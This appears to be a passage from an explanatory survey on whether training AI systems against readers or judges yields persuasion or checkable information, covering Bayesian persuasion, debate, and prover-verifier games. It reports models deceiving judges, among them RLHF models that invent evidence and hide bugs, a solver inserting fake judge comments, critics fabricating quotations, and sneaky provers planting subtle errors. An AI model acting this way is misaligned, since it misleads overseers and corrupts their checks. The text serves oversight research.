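The simple instructions in the first row are nearly the same as those Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave the student when training their tutor. Models given only instructions wrote messages that were too formal and too long, and they gave the right answer too often. The trained Llama model sounded more like a student, but its messages were too short, at 2.3 words compared with 4.1 for real students, and it rarely made the same mistakes as they did. Even with the summary in the last row, which includes information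 about the conversation to be predicted, the model made the same mistake as the real student less than a fifth of the time. Three people with experience of teaching maths rated 190 of the exchanges and found a similar pattern.

These scores are low partly because the test is hard. Nobody can predict exactly what a child will type next, and a model that makes a different but equally typical mistake gets no credit. The study doesn't measure whether tutors trained on simulated students fail with real ones. But correcting mistakes is a large part of tutoring, and a tutor gets little practice at it if its simulated student makes few of the usual ones. Scarlatos and colleagues warn that this could make educational tools worse, and recommend trials with real students before wide use.

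### Making messages more portable

The most direct remedy is to train with several consumers and reward the producer for their average accuracy. Suppose the producer in the flight example had four consumers, and only one reacted to the harbour phrase. The phrase would then raise average accuracy by about 16 points and the fact about time zones would raise it by about 61, so training would favour the fact. But naming the option would still raise it by 65 points, and exploiting a quirk that all four consumers shared would earn as much reward as before.

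Rakotonirina and colleagues tried a version of this with their five-token prompts, using one model to propose candidate tokens and another to choose among them. Prompts from BERT-base alone averaged 24.7% on the thirteen models other than BERT-base and T5-large. When BERT-base proposed and T5-large chose, the average on the same thirteen rose to 27.4%, while accuracy on BERT-base itself fell from 50.1% to 41.1%. The more general prompts contained more real English words and depended less on word order. The results depended heavily on which models were paired. Prompts from T5-large and GPT-2 together averaged 16.0% across all fifteen models, lower than prompts from either one alone. Even the best mixture did little better than always naming the most common answer for each kind of fact, which would score 26.9%.

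Paraphrasing the message before the consumer reads it should remove any benefit that depends on exact wording. If accuracy drops sharply after a faithful paraphrase, a quirk of the consumer is a likely cause. The test works better on sentences than on gibberish such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", which has no clear paraphrase. The closest evidence comes from *RLPrompt*, where performance fell when prompts were forced to be fluent, which suggests that much of the reward depended on strange wording. Paraphrasing would not remove the benefit of a message that names the answer.

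Testing on enough held-out consumers shows whether any of this has worked. Testing the Flash Lite chess prompt on only one other model would have left a two-in-seven chance of picking one that it didn't harm. The held-out models should come from different families and include some about as capable as the training consumer, since those are likely to have similar gaps. They also must not be used in any decision about training. Using a model to choose the final version of the producer makes that model a training consumer, and the producer may then suit its quirks as well.

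None of these checks can find a quirk that all the models share, so messages meant for people need to be tested on people. The test can be small. In the cartoon-scene game, 400 human judgements per speaker were enough to show that one speaker's messages worked much better on its fixed listener than on people.

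## Does the training produce persuasion or information?

A message can persuade every reader, human or model, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This happens in the standard example of Bayesian persuasion, from 2011, even though nobody in it lies.

A prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. At the start, the judge thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, such as by choosing which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must report the outcome truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works and convicts if, after hearing the outcome, the chance of guilt is at least 0.5.

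Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. An investigation that always uncovers the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can do better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent:

P(points to guilt) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(guilty | points to guilt) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The judge now convicts 60% of defendants, though only 30% are guilty. The verdict is right for the guilty (30% of cases) and for the innocent people the judge still acquits (40%), so the judge is right 70% of the time, the same as when acquitting everyone. The investigation provides information, because it raises the chance of guilt from 30% to 50% for the defendants it implicates. That is enough to change verdicts without making them more accurate overall. A more careful judge would do no better, because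 this one already draws the correct conclusion from every report.

If the prosecutor were rewarded for correct verdicts instead of convictions, the best choice would be an investigation that uncovers everything, and the judge would always be right.

### When blind trust earns the full reward

Rewarding correctness removes the incentive to argue for a fixed conclusion whether or not it is true, but it doesn't always favour messages that a reader can check. Suppose a producer answers questions without seeing the answer key and is right 80% of the time. A consumer that simply adopts its answers is also right 80% of the time. If the producer's messages let the consumer find and correct half of the errors, the consumer is right 90% of the time, so in this case training favours such messages.

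Suppose instead that the trainer gives the producer the right answers. A consumer that trusts the producer blindly is then always right, so a message that helps it check can't earn more reward than one that merely gets it to agree. After training, the producer no longer has the answers and is wrong a fifth of the time again, but it may have learned to write messages that discourage checking.

The incentive also weakens as the producer improves. Suppose that checking lets the consumer correct half of the producer's errors but also makes it reject 5% of the right answers. If the producer is right with probability a, the consumer's accuracy is:

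0.95 · a + 0.5 · (1 − a)

When the producer is right 80% of the time, checking gives 86%, compared with 80% from blind trust. When the producer is right 98% of the time, checking gives only 94%, compared with 98% from blind trust. Checking raises the reward only while the producer's accuracy, a, is below about 0.91. A very accurate producer could therefore learn to win trust instead of supporting its answers, even if it never sees the answer key.

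### Training on human approval

Without an answer key, trainers often have to reward approval. Wen and colleagues tested the consequences in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used the standard method, with a reward that reflects human preferences, to train models on programming problems and questions about long stories. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an output was correct.

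After training, the models convinced people more often but did not solve more of the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 on the programming problems. Though nobody had asked them to, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. The reward depended on what people could notice in a few minutes, so the models were rewarded as much for hiding an error as for avoiding one.

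### Adding an opponent

One remedy is to give the producer an opponent who gains when it loses. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor's 60% conviction rate depends on leaving the judge's estimate of the chance of guilt at exactly 0.5. If the defence could order another test, even a weak one could lower that estimate to just below 0.5 for most of the defendants who would have been convicted. The prosecutor's best response is to uncover everything, so that no doubt is left for the defence to exploit.

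In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue for different answers while a judge with less knowledge or ability picks the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, so that honesty would be the best strategy.

The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels and was not trained further. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one to support the true digit and the other to support a wrong one. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. With four, it was 85.2%, compared with 48.2%. The debaters chose their moves by search and were not trained. The experiment did not test a helper working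 without an opponent, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the contest.

### Debaters who can read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo debated questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, arguing for opposite answers over three rounds. A judge who couldn't read the story then had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story and quote it, and a program marked each genuine quotation as verified.

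In consultancy, the alternative to debate, one model argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. The researchers assigned this consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. They made consultants and debaters more persuasive by best-of-N selection, in which another model that, like the judge, hadn't read the story picked the most convincing of N arguments. N was 16 for the main comparison. This method rewards approval without changing any model's weights.

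| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. The human results come from 21 trained annotators. Letting them question the debaters didn't change their accuracy.

More importantly, raising N made both consultants and debaters more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy fell with consultants and rose with debaters. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, so selection improved a lone consultant's case more when the answer was wrong. In a debate, the side with the right answer had an advantage, which was larger when the debaters were more skilful.

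The consultancy scores for model judges partly reflect how agreeable the judge was. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, note that it agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Let A be the rate at which a judge accepts right answers and B the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Because consultants argue for each equally often, the judge's accuracy is:

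(A + 1 − B) / 2

Suppose a consultant argues for the correct answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half. If the judge agrees with the consultant 90% of the time overall, it must agree at least 80% of the time when the consultant argues for a wrong answer, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%. In a debate, the judge can't agree with both debaters because they argue for different answers.

Khan and colleagues also tested the quotations and the arguments separately. Model judges did best when they saw only quotations, worse with both quotations and arguments, and worst with only arguments. Judges could learn about the story from the verified quotations, while the surrounding prose mostly helped whoever was defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this kind of evidence, since without it a debater could invent a different story in which the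 wrong answer is right.

### Training the debaters

Arnesen and colleagues replaced selection with training. They first trained their debater, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate transcripts of debates between people and between GPT-4 models. It then debated against itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from both. The reward for each speech was an approval reward, the judge's average confidence in that side when the debates that followed it ended. Direct preference optimisation then made the speech with the higher reward more likely.

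The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge, because the ordinary version agreed with consultants 72% of the time even before the consultants were trained to persuade. They kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. They also trained a consultant in the same way, but without an opponent.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions. Training also raised the rate at which the judge accepted the consultant's answer from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear change. By the formula above, accuracy stays constant only if A and B rise by the same amount, so the consultant had become more persuasive in the strict sense: it was better at defending both right and wrong answers.

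The two models also wrote differently. The debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story after training as before. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this figure was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from its first. When GPT-4o judged the same models, its ranking of the debaters had a correlation of 0.98 with the training judge's. For the consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that some of what they had learned depended on quirks of the training judge.

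Arnesen and colleagues also tested stronger forms of consultancy, in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer. The consultants never see each other's speeches.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with a debate than with a single consultant, and seven of those points came from hearing both sides, which does not require an opponent. Replies seem to have contributed little, since judges were as accurate on single-round debates, where neither side could reply, as on longer ones. The opponent may matter more during training, because repetition and unsupported claims look weak beside a speech full of evidence.

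### A critic in the training loop

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained much stronger models and looked at whether the producer's own answers improved. The producer, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solved hard maths problems, and a weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right. The producer's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

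With no opponent, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. One tactic was to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge voted. If the solver received r, the critic received 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed 45% of the gap. The gain of two points is small, but the stability is valuable because without an answer key, nobody would know when accuracy had peaked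 and training should stop.

A smaller experiment suggests why persuasion is easy to learn. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at maths did. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

The critic is also rewarded for swaying the judge, and its behaviour reflected this. In early runs it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to concede rarely and to quibble about the wording of problems. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made that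 judge more reliable, though the replies used capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads the players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

They contrast their results with another experiment from 2026, in which a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters debated easier maths problems before a Llama judge with 8 billion. The solver's accuracy rose in that experiment too, but the critic learned to make harsh, groundless attacks, sometimes after agreeing with the solution, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. A producer can therefore improve while the consumer's verdicts get worse.

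It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues cite experiments with best-of-N selection in which adding a critic helped but optimising it brought little further gain. In their own early runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic.

In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic when the judge reached the right verdict on solutions from a fixed model. The critic improved only slowly. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the reward depended on its own verdict, so it didn't lack the ability. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge's verdict was too hard to change. A correctness reward removes the incentive to mislead, but it can be easier for a critic to exploit a judge's weaknesses than to persuade the judge of the truth.

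### Debates that don't help

Consultancy may also look worse than it is when the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time, since a model in normal use would argue for the answer it believes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this requirement by having a model solve a problem and defend its own solution. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. The judge saw the problem and the solution in both versions, and the experiments did not train any of the models.

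The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The score, out of 100, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
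| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are not statistically significant, and the first shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The critic helped mainly by getting judges to reject wrong solutions. For example, a critic might point out an input on which a program fails, and the judge could check it. Replies made no measurable difference, as in Arnesen and colleagues' debates.

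Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairs, where judges checked much less after receiving a critic's message. This is only a hypothesis, because there were just five pairs and the three that benefited were also the most capable.

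Weak judges can also become less accurate after a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. The debaters' advantage was their general ability and knowledge, and they had no hidden text to quote from. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate.

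| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. People who heard a single consultant did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The human gain from debate is encouraging but calls for caution, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only modestly above it. About half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic, which helps explain the low starting point.

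The model judges usually knew the answer already, so a debate had more chances to mislead them than to inform them. In another test, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true or a false belief about the topic. After the debate, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false one. Both groups moved further towards their starting belief, though they had read the same kinds of arguments. Some other models did correct false beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, though it was still wrong about four times out of five.

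The newer experiments therefore narrow the earlier conclusion. Debate helped most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked but could check, such as a quotation from a hidden story or an input that breaks a program. It helps less reliably when the judge has to weigh arguments it can't check.

### Rewarding the reader's forecast

Another remedy keeps a single producer but asks the reader for more than an answer. A 1-or-0 correctness reward doesn't depend on how sure the reader is of its answer. Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". A message that leaves the reader 60% sure of "yes" and one that leaves it 95% sure both lead it to answer "yes", so both earn an average reward of 0.6.

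A scoring rule for forecasts separates them. Let q be the probability that the reader gives to the true answer, and let the reward be ln q. The average reward for each message is:

60% sure: 0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.4 · ln 0.4 = −0.67

95% sure: 0.6 · ln 0.95 + 0.4 · ln 0.05 = −1.23

The honest message scores higher because the rule heavily penalises confidence in a wrong answer. The score is highest when the reader is 60% confident, so the producer does best by making the reader exactly as sure as the evidence warrants. If the producer has better evidence, it can score higher by passing that on.

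Band and colleagues built a training method on this idea in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write paragraphs that state its confidence, such as an estimated 30% chance that something is true. A simulated reader used each paragraph to give probabilities for the answers to a related question, and the model earned more reward when those forecasts were better. Its readers made better-calibrated forecasts than readers of models trained to be factual, meaning that answers they thought 70% likely were right closer to 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same. Calibration also improved with human readers and on scientific and biomedical questions.

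This method directly penalises the confident tone that approval rewards encourage. It still needs an answer key, and it depends on how the simulated reader responds to words such as "probably". It also doesn't solve the problem of blind trust. A producer that sees the right answers in training can earn the maximum reward by calling each one certain. Even if the producer honestly says "I'm 70% sure", readers learn how far to trust the answer but get no way to check it.

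## Does training against a checker make messages checkable?

A message is checkable if its reader can use it to confirm a right answer and no message could make a wrong answer pass the same check. For example, a producer can support the claim that 8,051 is not a prime number by writing "83 × 97", and anyone who can multiply can confirm it. If the number were prime, no such message would exist, so even a very persuasive producer could not convince a reader who does the multiplication.

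Computer scientists study exchanges like this as interactive proofs. The producer is the prover, which may be far more capable than its reader but need not be honest. The consumer is the verifier, which is weaker but trusted. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the two standard requirements, where ε_c and ε_s are error rates:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, the verifier accepts the honest prover's proof with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
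- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever any prover writes.

Soundness covers every message a prover could write, including ones that never came up in training. A consumer that accepts an honest producer's messages without checking them can be right every time and still lack soundness, so high accuracy in training is not evidence of soundness.

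### The order of play

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed training for both properties through a game. The verifier earns reward for the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and the prover earns reward when the verifier says "yes", right or wrong. If q is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer, each player tries to minimise a loss:

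verifier's loss = −ln q(right answer)

prover's loss = −ln q("yes")

The prover gets an approval reward, which led to persuasion in several experiments in the previous section. But here the verifier also learns from an answer key. The prover's and verifier's interests coincide when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

Anil and colleagues worked out where the game settles if each player chooses its best strategy. The result depends on which player commits to a strategy first, and on whether the players see the problem before or after committing.

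| Order of commitment | Where the game can settle |
|---|---|
| Verifier first, then the prover, with the problem revealed after the verifier commits | Always on a complete and sound check |
| Both at once, then the problem | On a complete and sound check, or on a verifier that ignores the prover |
| Prover, then verifier, then the problem | On messages that carry no information |
| Problem revealed before the verifier commits | On a verifier that states the answer without checking anything |

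When the players commit to their strategies at the same time, they can get stuck. For example, a sender might raise the same flag whatever the weather, so the receiver ignores it.

Anil and colleagues call the failure that occurs when the prover commits first "flood-the-zone". Suppose half of the claims are true. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 each time, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages instead sort the claims into two equal groups, one 90% true and the other 10% true, the verifier adjusts its probabilities to match, and the prover's average loss rises to (0.11 + 2.30) / 2, or 1.20. The prosecutor in the courtroom example also committed first but gained by revealing something, because the judge convicted whenever the chance of guilt reached 0.5. With the loss function used here, any information raises the prover's loss on false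 claims more than it lowers it on true ones.

When the verifier commits first, it can choose a rule such as "accept only if the factors multiply to the number". The prover then does best by supplying real factors whenever they exist. Any other rule would make the verifier less accurate, so this rule is its best choice. The proof assumes that a perfect check exists and that the players can find their best strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day show that it also requires restricting the players' strategies. Without those restrictions, the game can settle on an invalid check even though a valid one exists.

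Anil and colleagues tried the game on two small tasks. In one, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign hidden in a 10 × 10 image, but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there and check the colour itself. When the image had no plus of the right colour, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it.

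The researchers then froze the verifier and attacked it, either by training the prover further or by optimising the messages directly. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99% of false ones. They ran the same attack on a verifier that had trained with a cooperative prover, one that always argued for the right answer. That verifier also accepted every true claim, but it didn't reject a single false one. (The paper's tables label these rejection figures "precision", but precision can't be zero when a verifier accepts every true claim. The term in the captions, specificity, fits the numbers.)

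The cooperative prover is similar to a producer with a correctness reward. Its messages were always honest, so the verifier learned to accept them instead of learning to check them.

### An opponent that exploits private codes

A hostile sender can also stop codes from working, such as the one in which height meant pneumonia and hair colour meant a cold. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) trains three players. Merlin and Morgana each show a classifier, Arthur, part of an image. Merlin tries to get Arthur to name the right class, while Morgana tries to get it to name a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them chose the part it sees and may answer "Don't know!".

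Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and every picture contains sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin can show the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, and Arthur learns this code. Morgana can then show the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, which leaves Merlin with only the features that differ between the classes, such as a hull.

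Wäldchen and colleagues turned this into a guarantee. A feature's precision is the chance that another image containing it belongs to the same class. If the two classes are equally common, the average precision of Merlin's features is at least:

1 − ε_c − k · ε_s / (1 − ε_c + k · ε_s)

Here ε_c is how often Merlin fails to get Arthur to name the right class, and ε_s is how often Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong one. Each rate is for the class where it is highest, and both can be measured on test images. If both are 5% and k is 1, precision is at least 90%. If k is 6, the guaranteed minimum falls to 71%.

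The factor k grows if Morgana is worse than Merlin at finding the same features, or if the data have an awkward structure. In the paper's example, one class has six pictures with a single fruit each and one picture with all six fish. The other class has six pictures with a single fish each and one picture with all six fruits. If Merlin shows a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second, he succeeds on six pictures in seven, and Morgana can exploit only the two pictures with six objects. Yet each fruit or fish appears once in each class, so seeing it identifies the class with a precision of only 50%. Nobody can yet calculate k for realistic data, so the guarantee rests on the assumption that k is small.

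A test with census records resembles the loan experiment in which tone stood in for nationality. The researchers trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature of each record, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. Without training against Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, which hid the discrimination without ending it. With training against Morgana, Merlin went back to showing sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide sex again, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, about what guessing would give.

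The opponent removes arbitrary codes but not real correlations. For example, Merlin could use marital status and family relationship to convey sex when the researchers left in these fields, which they had otherwise removed from the records. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the method from pixels to higher-level concepts and also includes an option to reject.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

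In all these games the verifier reads and decides. Hammond and Adam-Day compared them with games in which the verifier can also ask questions. In theory, more interaction allows a verifier to check harder problems:

| Exchange | Problems that an ideal verifier can check |
|---|---|
| One message from one prover | NP |
| Merlin and Morgana | MA |
| Debate between two provers | PSPACE |
| Conversation with one prover | PSPACE |
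| Separate conversations with two provers | NEXP |

NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a number's factors. MA is similar, but the verifier can use random choices. PSPACE contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and NEXP contains problems with solutions too long to read in full. Two provers who can't talk to each other help because the verifier can compare their answers, as police do when they question suspects separately.

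In their first experiment, the task was to decide whether two networks of about ten points each had the same structure. A verifier that could exchange messages with one prover learned to do this almost perfectly. It can send the prover a point in one network and request the matching point in the other, which would be impossible if it couldn't send messages.

In the other, more realistic experiment, GPT-4o mini was the verifier and had to decide whether a Python program met its specification or contained a small bug, with GPT-4o as prover. After eight rounds of training, every kind of exchange did better than a verifier trained alone, and the two kinds of conversation gained most, at around 11%. Part of this advantage came from a weak baseline, because the lone verifier had learned only from its own correct verdicts and had come to reject too many programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced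 some of its verdicts with the true labels during training, its accuracy rose a lot. Interaction also reduced the share of programs that the verifier got wrong on all ten attempts, a measure closer than accuracy to what soundness requires.

They also describe zero-knowledge versions, in which the verifier learns only that a claim is true, so a message can be checkable without teaching its reader anything else.

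### Helpful and sneaky solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to language models and tested the results on people. The OpenAI team used GPT-4-family models and school maths problems with known answers. They wanted legible solutions, meaning ones a reader can follow well enough to spot any errors.

One model plays two provers, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. The sneaky prover should write solutions with a subtle flaw and a wrong answer that the verifier also accepts. A round of training goes like this:

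1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers right and wrong.
2. The trainers fix the verifier. The prover starts from its own original weights and learns by reinforcement learning in both roles, with a small KL penalty.
3. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's examples, and the next round begins.

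The prover trains against a fixed verifier within each round, but any weakness it finds becomes training data for the next verifier. The two models also learn from different problems.

In the theoretical version, the verifier's payoff is highest when it correctly classifies an equal mixture of helpful and sneaky solutions. Let v be the verifier's score, and let f be 1 if a solution fits its role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 otherwise. The prover's payoff, r(v, f), must meet two conditions:

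r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

A solution that fits its role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, a more convincing one gets a higher reward. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits first and the provers can use any strategy, the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound checks, but this guarantee doesn't extend to real networks.

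The researchers tried three reward functions. The table shows the reward each would give a solution with a score of 1.0 or −0.5 if the average score for that problem and role is 0.2.

| Solution | Signed reward | Gated reward | Approval only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits its role, score 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Doesn't fit, score 1.0 | −0.8 | −2 | 1.0 |
| Fits its role, score −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
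| Doesn't fit, score −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

For a score above the average, the signed reward is the distance from the average, with a minus sign if the solution doesn't fit the prover's role. Any other score gets −1. This reward breaks the first condition, because an unconvincing right answer from the helpful prover can get less than a convincing wrong one, but it still worked best.

The gated reward follows the theory more closely but trained worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this happened because the provers quickly developed different styles. A very small model could tell helpful from sneaky solutions throughout this training, so the verifier could succeed by recognising style without learning to spot errors. With the signed reward, a very small model did no better than chance at this by the last round.

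The sneaky role seems essential. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) analyses a simplified game of this type and finds that without a sneaky player, the game always settles on the easiest evidence and the lowest standard for accepting it.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover on correct answers alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right became slower and less accurate as this training went on, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

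With the game, by contrast, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds passed. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths, and its answers were much more accurate. Nobody had trained the prover on human judgements, so the legibility it learned from a small verifier had carried over to people. The main study collected nearly 16,000 judgements. The researchers excluded four of its 75 contractors because they did no better than chance.

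The helpful prover was still less accurate than the one trained on correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other.

The main study used the helpful prover's own right and wrong solutions, so it tested whether people could spot unintentional mistakes. Whether they can spot deliberate ones is less clear. In one solution that the sneaky prover wrote late in training, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and charges each person $100 instead of $75. Every other step is sound, and the verifier gave the solution a high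 score.

People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but the pilot was flawed. Ten contractors judged the rounds in order over about a month, with a minute per solution, so practice may have raised their later scores or fatigue may have lowered them. If the fall is real, training made sneaky solutions more convincing to people even as the verifier became harder to fool.

The verifier did become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers from scratch against the verifiers from each round, and these provers generally needed more training to find a weakness in later verifiers. None succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers from after the first round that had a hundredth of the prover's training compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the last of the five rounds.

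### The size of the verifier

The game gave similar results when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. In one solution to a problem about people's ages, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would define "useful concepts" before working out a sum in dollars.

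When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. A capable verifier may also accept solutions a weaker reader couldn't follow, which would explain the poor legibility. The researchers can't rule out badly chosen settings at either extreme, and the human results for the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot.

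### Approval as the only reward

The remaining reward in the table depends only on the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues call this version iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. There are no helpful or sneaky roles. In each round, the prover trains until it exploits the verifier so thoroughly that fewer than 20% of the prover's answers are right. The next verifier then trains on right and wrong solutions collected as the prover's accuracy fell.

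The prover generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and larger verifiers allowed it to reach a higher accuracy before collapsing. In the debate experiments with maths problems, a lone solver's accuracy peaked and then fell against a fixed judge. Retraining the judge on the solver's successful tricks can apparently delay that fall.

However, verifiers trained this way only sometimes became more resistant to the sneaky provers of the main game. Human accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds, but this result also comes from the pilot. Kirchner and colleagues conclude that they lack evidence that legibility improved for people. The method also still needs an answer key to teach the verifier which solutions are wrong.

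All of these results come from school maths, where solutions follow a fairly standard form. Forty-five seconds is enough to follow a few lines of arithmetic but not a long proof or a large program. The researchers can only hope that legibility learned elsewhere carries over to questions with no known answers, and they did not test this.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

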